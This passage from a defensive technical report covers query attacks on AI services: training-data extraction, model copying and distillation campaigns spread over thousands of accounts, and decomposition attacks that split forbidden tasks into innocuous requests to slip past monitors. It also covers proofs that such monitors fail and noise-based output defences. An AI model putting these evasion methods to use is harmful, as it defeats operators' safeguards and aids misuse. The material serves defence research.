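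Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly flagged as training data for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were training texts. They calculated how likely the model was to continue each text correctly for 50 tokens, given the first 50. For the easiest of the 713, the chance of success per try, p, was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of extracting it. At one query a minute, that takes 160 days, so a rate limit would be a real obstacle. An attacker who can tell that a text was in the training data can't necessarily extract it.

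This model saw each text only once. Developers' training data often contains many copies of the same passage, and models memorise such passages much better. If p is 0.1, 22 tries give a 90% chance of extracting the passage. Extraction can also be cheap when the attacker will accept any training text. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, or about two cents per passage.

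OWASP estimates that extracting sensitive training data takes dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs. That is plausible for memorised text, but far too low for text like that in Hayes and colleagues' experiment. Defenders should check how often sensitive passages occur in the training data before using the estimate.

### Copying exact parameters

Copying all of a large language model's billions of parameters would take an enormous number of queries. However, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could recover one layer.

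The final layer of a language model turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Every complete list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h lists. An attacker who collects more than h complete lists of scores can use linear algebra to recover both h and the final layer, except for the choice of coordinates.

For OpenAI's Ada model, h was 1,024, so little more than a thousand complete lists of scores would have been enough. OpenAI's API returned only the highest few scores, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, and the researchers used this to read the hidden scores a few at a time. This took millions of queries instead of about a thousand, but the queries were so short that recovering the final layers of Ada and Babbage cost less than $20. The researchers estimated that the same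 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Price had not been an obstacle to the attack, but a strict rate limit could have been. Ten million queries take 19 years at one a minute, but 33 hours at 5,000 a minute. The attack did not recover any of the other layers, so it did not produce a working copy of the model.

### Copying general behaviour

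Most people who copy a model want one that gives similar answers. They get it by distillation and don't need the original's parameters. According to OWASP, the number of queries this takes is proportional to the diversity of the inputs that the model handles. The attacker has to see how the target responds in each region of its input space, and learns little about one region from answers in another.

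Copying even a simple image classifier can take millions of queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier without any of its training pictures by training a second network to generate useful queries. The copy reached 92% of the original's accuracy after 20 million queries. Copying a classifier of house numbers took 2 million. At one cent each, 20 million queries would cost $200,000. They would take 38 years at one query a minute but less than three days at 5,000 a minute, so the limit has to be fairly strict, or the operator also needs a cap on total spending.

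Returning only labels makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a label-only attack whose copies reached about 93% of the target's performance on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. An attacker who has pictures resembling the target's training data can query with them, but *D-ADD* notes that someone with enough such pictures could train a comparable model without copying anything.

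A general-purpose language model handles far more varied inputs than these classifiers, so copying it broadly takes a great many queries. The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 relied on many accounts to send them. Volume limits help here because they force the attacker to open more accounts or wait longer.

### Copying one skill

An attacker who wants only one skill may need far fewer examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini. They chose the problems for quality, difficulty and variety. The table shows how many problems the model then solved out of the 30 in a 2024 American mathematics competition.

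| Training examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| none | 8 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 selected | 15 |
| all 59,000 | 16 |

Training on the 1,000 selected examples worked almost as well as training on all 59,000, although differences of a few problems could be due to chance. *LIMO* (2025), by Ye and colleagues, similarly reports that the same open model solved 57% of the competition's problems after training on 817 examples.

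However, selecting the training examples can take many more queries than there are examples. The s1 researchers had Gemini answer all 59,000 questions before they selected 1,000, and they used the length of its reasoning as one sign of difficulty. At one query a minute, 59,000 queries take 41 days and 1,000 take 17 hours. An attacker who can judge the questions without the target's help, or who downloads someone else's selection, needs only the 1,000 queries.

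A thousand examples are also unlikely to transfer a skill. The open model had probably seen a great deal of mathematics, and the examples may only have taught it to reason at length before answering. Two experiments support this explanation. Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the LIMO examples, and it solved only about a tenth of the competition problems. It should have gained much more if the examples themselves contained the skill. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues trained a model on 17,000 worked solutions, and then on solutions that ended in wrong answers. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, while shuffling the steps lowered it much more. The model seems to have learned the form of a long argument more than its mathematical content.

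This distinction matters for estimating N, though it may not matter much to a provider whose competitor ends up with a better model either way. If an open model already has most of the knowledge that a skill requires, a defender should assume that about a thousand well-chosen answers are enough. A customer limited to 5,000 requests a minute can request that many in 12 seconds. If the skill depends on knowledge that open models lack, the attacker has to extract that knowledge too and will need many more queries, though none of these experiments measured how many.

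## Attacks spread over accounts, days and harmless-looking requests

Copying a language model broadly takes millions of queries, and the companies accused of doing it sent them through thousands of accounts. A per-account limit holds back such an attacker only if further accounts are expensive or hard to open. Suppose an attack needs N queries at a price of q each, a new account costs a, and each account lasts for L queries before the operator closes it. The attacker then pays about

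N × q + (N / L) × a,

with N / L rounded up to a whole number of accounts. An operator can raise a by checking customers more carefully and lower L by closing suspicious accounts sooner. Both make a long attack more expensive. An attack of 20 queries usually needs only one account, so closing accounts sooner hardly affects it.

### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that the company attributes to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

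The average is only about 670 exchanges per account. At the 4,000 requests a minute that Anthropic allowed its lowest standard tier in December 2026, one account could send 16 million requests in less than three days. With answers of 500 tokens, it would take two weeks because of the token limit. Limits may have been lower during the campaigns, but the attackers didn't need 24,000 accounts for speed alone.

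Using many accounts also helped the attackers avoid detection and continue after accounts were closed. A weak monitor that flags one query in a thousand would raise about 16,000 flags over the whole operation but would never flag about half the accounts. Anthropic says the attackers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

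Anthropic still linked many of the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular researchers at the company. Moonshot's varied account types made its campaign harder to recognise. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

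This account comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. It covers only the campaigns Anthropic detected, so it may omit more careful attackers. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They said these companies had collected billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, spreading their requests over accounts, models and platforms. Some requests went directly to the developers'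 APIs and others went through cloud providers or aggregators, which sell access to many models through one interface.

An attacker who uses several platforms can weaken even a total limit across all accounts, because each operator counts only the requests that reach its own systems. One person may have many accounts, but the agencies also described teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk, so one account may serve many people.

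China rejected the accusations the next day. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called them baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

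The dispute is partly about whether distillation is wrong. It is legitimate when the model's owner permits it, and CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own use of other people's work. Either way, if the accusations are even roughly accurate, a well-funded attacker can get tens of thousands of accounts at a major provider, so k in the delay formula can be that large.

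### What another account costs

Lawfare reports that Chinese users can buy access to Claude for 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers, known as transfer stations, register accounts in bulk to collect free credits and split one subscription among several customers. Some also charge for a leading model but send requests to a cheaper one.

At the same discount, the 10,000 queries that cost $350 at GPT-6 Astra's list price would cost between $35 and $105. The buyer doesn't have to open an account, so a is zero in the cost formula.

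Lawfare also reports that resellers sell logs of their customers' requests and answers to model developers for distillation. Ordinary users with real questions wrote these queries, and the misuse began only when someone sold the answers, so a monitor that looked for suspicious queries would have found little.

A stricter identity check raises the price of an account. OpenAI's lowest paid tier costs $5 to enter, and the attacker can spend that $5 on queries. At that price, 24,000 accounts cost $120,000, or 0.75 cents for each of 16 million exchanges. If an identity check raised the cost of a fraudulent account to $50, the accounts would cost $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents per exchange. That is about twice the 3.5 cents that a typical query to GPT-6 Astra costs, so it could make large-scale copying much less attractive, but an attacker with a 20-query jailbreak would pay for only one $50 account.

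Identity checks may still deter that attacker, because someone who has shown a passport has more reason to fear being traced. But the checks also make legitimate users hand over documents that a thief could steal from the provider. People without accepted documents lose access, as do people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as some journalists and dissidents.

In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Providers often give such customers easier terms because they have little money or unusual needs, so tighter checks fall partly on the people the programmes are meant to help. Anthropic's disclosure gives no figure for how many fraudulent accounts the checks prevented.

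Vetted access goes further, since the operator approves each customer for a particular use before offering a risky capability. This suits a capability that few people need, because the operator can examine a few hundred applications closely, but it would be unworkable for a general chatbot with millions of users. It also favours large institutions, which can document their purpose more easily than independent researchers can. A vetted programme attracts attackers when it offers something that ordinary accounts lack, as the abuse of security research programmes suggests.

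Providers can also share what they know, which is the most direct defense against an attacker who spreads queries over several providers, none of which sees the whole pattern. Anthropic says it exchanges technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that evidence from industry partners supported some of its attributions. The joint advisory calls for more such sharing among American companies, the government and allied nations.

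Sharing information between providers also spreads mistakes. An internet address may belong to a whole university, and a payment card may be stolen. If one provider wrongly lists a customer and the others act on the list, that customer loses access to all of them. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing recent, specific indicators instead of names, and by treating a match as a reason to investigate.

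### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% reduction

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure refers to the tokens of Claude's reasoning text. It doesn't measure how much the harvesting of ordinary answers fell.

According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts how reasoning text can move between accounts, uses classifiers to block requests that try to extract it, and punishes persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic introduced these measures together, so the overall figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

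The account measures rely on linking accounts to each other. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that Anthropic combines signals from several accounts, such as similar wording, payment methods and timing. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. At 4,000 requests a minute, an account can still send 480,000 requests in two hours, so fast bans work much better if new accounts start with low limits.

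Charging for blocked queries raises c, the price of a flagged query in Salmani and colleagues' cost formula. This affects an attacker who makes thousands of attempts far more than one who makes three.

Blocking also harms legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%, but if that rate applies to each request, a service with ten million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block up to 10,000 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, even when the customer received no answer, and that several developers had to change their software. Anthropic also says it gave up revenue from trillions of tokens of traffic.

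Anthropic measured these results on its own platform, without an independent audit. Some attackers may have moved to other providers or to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise, and the company says it doesn't know how long the safeguards will remain effective. Z.ai, which Anthropic accused of distilling Claude for its GLM-5.3 model, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Recognising similar queries from any account

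A monitor that compares each query with all earlier ones, whoever sent them, does not need to know which accounts belong to the same attacker. Blacklight, which University of Chicago researchers published in 2022, does this for image classifiers. It looks for the long series of nearly identical images that a search for an adversarial example produces.

Comparing every new picture with millions of old ones pixel by pixel would be slow, so Blacklight reduces each to a short fingerprint.

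1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes many small alterations.
2. It moves a window along the rounded pixels and computes a hash for each position. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the window changes.
3. It keeps a small, fixed number of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint, chosen by a rule that picks mostly the same ones for similar pictures.
4. It looks for earlier fingerprints that share many hashes with the new one, and flags the query if the overlap exceeds a threshold.

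Suppose a fingerprint has 50 hashes and the threshold is 25. If a small alteration changes a tenth of the windows, about 45 hashes stay the same and the detector flags the picture. Two unrelated pictures will hardly ever share 25 hashes. The comparison doesn't depend on which account sent either picture, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. The detector also stores only hashes, which reveal much less about users than their pictures would.

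Researchers have since shown that attackers who adapt to such detectors can defeat them.

Even against an attacker who doesn't adapt, the operator has to decide how many matches to tolerate. People often upload near-copies for legitimate reasons, such as the same news photo, several shots of one scene, or a picture they have just cropped. If 2% of a million legitimate daily uploads resemble an earlier one, blocking every match wrongly blocks 20,000 uploads a day. A lower similarity threshold catches larger alterations but also matches more innocent pictures.

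Suppose the operator accepts m versions of a picture in any period of W days and blocks the rest. An attack that needs N versions then takes at least about

(N / m − 1) × W days,

if N is a multiple of m and the attacker sends each batch of m at once. With 10 versions a day, a search of 1,000 queries takes 99 days, however many accounts the attacker has. In effect, the detector imposes a rate limit on each picture instead of each account, and it inconveniences ordinary users much less than a limit of 10 uploads a day would.

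Few-query attacks stay under this limit too. Cai and colleagues' method needs only about three queries per picture, and a one-query transfer attack produces no near-copies.

The limit's effect also depends on how long the detector keeps fingerprints. If it deletes them after a day, an attacker who sends 10 versions a day never exceeds the limit. If it keeps them for 30 days, the attacker can send only 10 versions a month, and 1,000 queries would take about eight years. But a detector that keeps fingerprints longer also matches more innocent uploads, and a monitor that stores the text of conversations would have to keep private material longer.

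Similar wording is a less reliable sign in language models, because people can ask for the same thing in many ways. TwinGate, a newer monitor, therefore compares the purposes of requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it searches all users' combined traffic for earlier requests with a matching purpose and can apply its decision on one to another. Like Blacklight, it doesn't depend on account data. It can help when an attacker rewords one request, but the requests in a decomposition attack have different purposes.

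### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

In a decomposition attack, the attacker privately runs a weak model that complies with any request but lacks the knowledge to complete a forbidden task. The weak model splits the task into smaller questions, a stronger and safer model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who wanted remote jobs under false identities and asked a language model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Many honest applicants ask for the same things, and only the purpose behind the whole series of requests was fraudulent.

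To measure how much this helps attackers, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a weak model can't answer and a safe model refuses to answer. They generated 4,800 candidates by making items from an existing test more dangerous and more difficult. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed, and then the 1,227 of those that safety-trained Claude models refused. After they removed the questions that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions remained.

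Each attack could make 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. The middle column gives the best result among four jailbreaks for each model.

| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
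| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition helped most against GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. It did about as well as the best jailbreak against the Claude models, and worse against Gemini. Attackers may therefore switch to decomposition if developers make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Twelve calls take 12 minutes at one query a minute, so a rate limit will hardly slow either kind of attack.

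The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates how much GPT-5 helped the attacker. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused nearly all the questions, which were multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Brown and colleagues therefore define uplift as the attack's success rate minus that of the weak model alone, which was close to guessing. By this measure, GPT-5 added roughly 25 percentage points instead of 49. The correct answers were also determined by agreement among three models. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out a biological procedure.

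GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the smaller, supposedly harmless questions, so an attacker who used all 12 calls would collect about six failures per task. A provider could count refusals towards a limit on violations, as X does with forbidden posts. It would have to set the limit carefully, because biology students will also ask questions that a cautious model refuses.

### Judging a user's whole history

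Brown and colleagues found that monitors which examine one request at a time were much worse at recognising decomposition than jailbreaks. In a map of the requests based on a language model's internal representations, jailbreaks lay near the forbidden questions, while most parts of decomposed tasks lay near ordinary biology questions. Each part looked more harmless when a task was split into more parts.

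They therefore also tested stateful monitors, which examine each user's series of requests, and describe them as promising. A history helps because weak evidence from each request adds up. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a user sends 12 requests, each of a kind twice as common among attackers as among other users. If the requests are independent, each one doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, so all 12 multiply the odds by 2^12, or 4,096. The probability that the user is an attacker rises from 0.01% to 29%.

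Even then, seven out of ten users with such a history would be innocent, so the operator should review these accounts before closing them. But the monitor has narrowed the search from 10,000 users to three or four. If the attacker sends each request from a different account, the probability never rises above 0.02% for any account, which is too low to be useful.

Per-user monitoring therefore requires a stable account or another way to link a user's requests, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Several later monitors that Sun and colleagues review have the same requirement. One of these, TurnGate, looks for the first answer in a conversation that would complete a harmful capability. It can find that answer only if the history it examines includes the earlier parts of the task.

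### Why identical traffic defeats any monitor

Sun and colleagues ask whether better monitoring could solve this problem without better linkage. They distinguish a linkable group, a set of requests that the service can connect, from an access coalition, whose members pool the answers they receive. An attacker with three unlinked accounts forms three linkable groups but one access coalition. A reseller's account is one linkable group that may serve several access coalitions.

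Their argument has five steps.

1. Some forbidden tasks can be divided into parts that a service should allow individually, because ordinary users ask for the same things.
2. An attacker can request the parts through accounts that the service can't link.
3. The attacker combines the answers on a private computer, outside the service's view.
4. The monitor has to decide from what the service can see: the requests, their order and timing, the accounts and other metadata.
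5. The same visible traffic can therefore arise in two ways. In one case, a single attacker receives parts A, B and C. In the other, three unrelated people each receive one part.

Any monitor will act the same way in both cases, because it has the same information. If it allows all three requests, the attacker succeeds in the first case, but if it blocks one, it refuses a legitimate request in the second. More computing power or a better classifier can't help, because even a perfect understanding of each request wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

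Further analysis of the same traffic can't help either. A monitor might examine the model's draft answers or its internal activity as well as the requests. But the service computes all of these from the requests, so they contain no new information about what happens to the answers afterwards. (This is the data-processing inequality of information theory, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source.)

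The conclusion follows from the premises, so its practical importance depends on how often they hold. The second premise failed in the campaigns Anthropic detected, where shared payment methods and coordinated timing exposed accounts. Sun and colleagues allow a monitor to use all such clues, so their impossibility result concerns attackers who leave none.

The first premise is also hard to meet. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 refused about half of the parts, so those tasks were not split into requests that a safe model would always answer. Nobody knows what share of seriously harmful tasks can be split into such requests.

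### How many false blocks protection would require

A monitor that can't distinguish attackers from other users can still reduce attacks by blocking some of both. Suppose a task has four necessary parts and the monitor blocks a share b of all requests for such parts, independently of one another. An attacker who tries each part up to t times gets all four with probability

(1 − b^t)^4.

| Share of requests blocked (b) | Attack success with 1 try per part | With 2 tries | With 5 tries |
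|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 16% | 50% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 44% | 10% | 42% | 94% |

Halving the success of an attacker who never retries requires the service to refuse about one in six legitimate requests of this kind. An attacker who retries once regains most of the lost success.

Sun and colleagues tested their theory on 91 programming-style tasks that language models refuse and that software can check automatically. The tasks require 365 distinct pieces of functionality, about four per task. They also collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces and added unrelated everyday requests. They varied which of the matching requests supplied the attacker's answer, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising the attacker's wording.

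They considered a monitor usable if it blocked at most 1% of the matching benign requests and at most 0.5% of those unrelated to the forbidden tasks. These caps are not especially strict. On a service with a million benign requests a day, 2% of them matching, a usable monitor could wrongly block up to 200 matching requests and 4,900 unrelated ones each day.

All ten monitors tested, including one that had an exact list of which request provided which piece, either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the caps. On task families new to the monitors, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and 100% of the time within two attempts.

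Attackers also benefit from learning whether a request was allowed. In another experiment, an attacker who learned only from this information succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach. The defender learns much less, because a blocked request doesn't reveal whether its sender was an attacker.

These rates don't measure completed harm, because the main measure counted an attack as successful once every necessary request had been allowed, even if the answers might not have worked together. Sun and colleagues also selected tasks whose parts all pass a stateless monitor, so the 99% success rate applies to tasks that suit decomposition, not to misuse in general.

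### When the history of an account is enough

Sun and colleagues identify one case that favours the defender. If the ordinary users who request the sensitive pieces have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, the service can refuse these requests from new accounts and allow them from established ones.

The number of false blocks depends on how many legitimate requests come from new accounts. A company that sells a specialised tool to a few hundred firms may get only 1% of its sensitive requests from new customers. It could block all of these, which would stop every attacker who uses new accounts, and stay within the 1% cap. A public chatbot might get 20% of such requests from people who have just signed up, so the same rule would block 20 times as many as the cap allows. If legitimate and malicious requests both come from new accounts that look alike, the monitor has to treat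 them the same way, and the table above applies.

The favourable case holds for attackers who follow a fixed plan and don't retry. Sun and colleagues prove that when attackers retry and learn from the results, their chance of success approaches certainty as the number of tries grows, even against the best possible monitor with any fixed low rate of false blocks. A service that relies on account history should therefore also limit retries, which again requires linking accounts or imposing a cost for each new one.

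### Evidence that would change the result

The proof covers only monitors that rely on the visible traffic, so it does not apply if a defender obtains other evidence or changes what the attacker can do with the answers.

Reliable identity checks can reveal that several accounts belong to one person, whose activity can then be monitored as a single history, which is easier. A cost for each new identity makes it expensive to spread an attack over many accounts, even though it doesn't reveal who owns them. If each part of a four-part task needs its own $50 account, the task costs $200 before any retries. This may stop someone who is just curious, but not a well-funded group.

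An operator can require authorisation for particular purposes. If only approved laboratories can get answers to certain virology questions, a request from anyone else no longer looks like ordinary use. However, the operator has to know in advance which questions are sensitive, and some legitimate users will have to apply for permission.

A service can also keep control of the answers. A coding service, for example, could use its own machines to run the programs it writes and not release the code. An attacker would then have to combine the parts where the service can see the result. Many customers want the code itself, so this works only for services that can deliver a finished result instead.

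## Giving away less with each answer

An operator who can't tell which accounts belong to an attacker can still make each answer less useful to the attacker. Halving the information in each answer should roughly double the work of an attacker who still has something to learn.

### Confidence scores and token probabilities

A classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 with four decimals can give 10,001 different answers, so each answer carries at most 13.3 bits. Rounding to two decimals lowers the maximum to 6.7 bits, and returning only "allowed" or "blocked" lowers it to 1 bit. Rounding can hinder an attacker more than these figures suggest, because a search that uses scores relies on tiny differences. If a small change to a picture lowers the score from 0.9213 to 0.9208, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.92 both times, and the attacker can't tell that the change helped.

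OWASP recommends rounding confidence scores, replacing them with coarse ranges or removing them. This slows membership inference, model copying and searches for adversarial examples. The exception is a system whose users need the scores. In medical decision support, for example, a doctor will treat a finding at 55% differently from one at 95%. Even for these systems, OWASP advises giving only as much detail as the task requires.

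Attackers can partly reconstruct a hidden score by sending slightly altered copies of an input and counting how often the label changes. If 80 of 100 copies keep the label, that 80% rate, which has a standard error of four percentage points, gives the attacker a rough idea of how far the input is from the decision boundary. This takes 100 queries, compared with one if the model returned scores. Withholding scores does not weaken attacks that never needed them, including OSLO (the one-query membership test) and the label-only version of Cai and colleagues' attack.

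A language model's equivalent of a confidence score is the probability it gives each token, which APIs return as a logarithm, or "logprob". Without token probabilities, Kaneko and Baldwin's adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries instead of a hundred. The 2024 extraction of a model's final layer would still have been possible without them, but would have taken more queries.

OpenAI seems to withhold log probabilities (logprobs) for most of its newer models. A user's post on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support logprobs. Another post, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says this has been true since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A third, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that those two models returned logprobs when the user turned reasoning off. On Google's forum, a reply in *OpenAI API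 compatibility and logprobs* says that Gemini doesn't provide them through its OpenAI-compatible interface, but it doesn't cover Google's other interfaces. These are forum posts about older models, so a defender should test the model they use.

The posts also show what legitimate users lose. One developer wanted logprobs as an easy way to estimate how sure the model was about a classification, and another asked what else could be used for that.

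Many applications built on language models return only text. *PLeak* (2024), a study of attacks that steal system prompts, points out that rounding can't protect these applications because they return no scores to round.

### Hidden reasoning

The text a model writes before its answer can help an attacker more than the answer does. Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks needed only a few dozen queries when the attacker could read this text, and the s1 researchers used Gemini's reasoning to train their model.

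Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a page of its 2025 developer documentation, says that Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, which keeps the benefits while preventing misuse. As of July 2026, Anthropic never returned the raw reasoning, and many of its models omitted even the summary by default. The customer's software receives a block that it sends back with the next request so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

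Anthropic encrypts these blocks, but it says users found they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. The company has changed the system to make this harder and reports that harvested reasoning text fell by 90% to 99%, which suggests that such measures can work, at least for a while.

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, customers still pay for it. Someone who receives a 300-token answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning pays for all 10,300 and can't check the count. Customers also lose one way to find the mistake behind a wrong answer. An attacker can still train a model on the answers.

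### Noise and averaging

Another option is to return scores but make them unreliable. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to a model's logits before converting them to probabilities. This is meant for accounts that a detector has flagged as possibly trying to copy the model, while other users get normal answers.

The noise is zero on average, so an attacker can reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If the noise in one answer has variance σ², the average of M answers has variance σ²/M, so cutting the variance to one sixteenth takes 16 queries per input. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers has a smaller worst-case error.

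One test used an image classifier with 64.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and added enough noise to cut its accuracy to about three quarters of that. The attacker had 25,000 pictures and trained a copy on the classifier's scores for them.

| Noise | Queries per picture | Accuracy of the copy | Time at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 60.5% | 17 days |
| new for each query | 1 | 50.0% | 17 days |
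| new for each query | 4 | 56.9% | 69 days |
| new for each query | 16 | 60.4% | 278 days |
| fixed for each picture | 16 | 50.3% | 278 days |

Noise of this kind multiplies the delay imposed by the rate limit. At 5,000 queries a minute, the attack that needs 16 times as many queries takes 80 minutes instead of 5, which would deter few attackers.

The last row shows an easy improvement. If the service derives the noise from the picture, the same picture always gets the same noise, so repeating the query is useless. The attacker then has to send 16 slightly different versions of each picture to get different noise each time, and a detector of near-copies such as Blacklight might detect them.

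Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a language model answering multiple-choice questions, adding noise to the scores for the answer letters. Without noise, training on 12,042 scored questions improved three small models by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. With noise at the same three-quarters setting, the smallest model still gained 2.3 points and the other two gained nothing.

A customer flagged by mistake loses about a quarter of the model's accuracy until someone lifts the flag. This is less severe than a ban, but the customer may not realise anything is wrong. If the service returns only labels, the noise has to make some of them wrong to have any effect.

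Adding noise is harder when the output is free text. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences against distillation, a formal privacy guarantee would require too much noise to be practical for text generation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) instead presents a method that changes the probabilities with which a model picks its words, to make the text less useful for training another model, and reports that a first version worked. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) re-examined that method in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* They found that whether it is judged to work depends on how many queries the attacker is assumed to make, how much data they have, and how they use the API. Defenders should therefore check which attacker a published success rate applies to.

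### Treating uncertain cases differently

Adding noise to every input harms every user, so *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding it only when the classifier is unsure. An attacker who relies on labels has to search close to the decision boundary. At the boundary, the two leading labels have equal scores, so neither can exceed 0.5. Most genuine pictures get a much higher top score, so they do not trigger the defence.

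On CIFAR-10, an earlier defence that added noise to every picture raised accuracy under a strong label-only attack by almost 13%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 30%. Zimmer and colleagues' selective approach raised accuracy under the same attack by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2%.

An operator could also refuse uncertain inputs or pass them to a person. A refusal would deny the attacker a label, but it would also reveal that the input is near the decision boundary. Honest users would lose the service on the cases they find hard themselves. Neither measure would stop an adversarial example that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

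### A defence that misdirects the search

Attackers can average out random noise in a model's scores by repeating a query. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that instead distorts the scores in a fixed way, so repeating a query returns the same misleading scores.

An attacker who can see the model's scores uses them to estimate which pixel changes most reduce the top label's lead over the runner-up. The defender has the model's parameters and can calculate the direction of those changes exactly. The defence then adjusts the returned scores so that the attacker's estimated direction differs as much as possible from the true one. It limits the total adjustment and never changes the top label, so accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same.

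Javeri and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per picture. The defense cut the success rate of one version of Square Attack from 97.9% to 33.8% against a ViT-B/16 classifier on ImageNet, and from 99.4% to 30.7% against a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10.

The attacks that still succeeded on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. The defence had already stopped the long searches, so a rate limit would add little. At one query a minute, attacks would still succeed on nearly a third of the pictures, after an average of 11 minutes.

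The researchers then adapted Square Attack in two ways. One averages ten answers, and the other, Pendulum, reverses the search direction when progress stalls. They compared their defence with AAA, which alters the scores so that progress can look like a setback, and with random logit scaling, which multiplies the logits by a random factor. The table gives success rates on ViT-B/16.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Better attack of the two |
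|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

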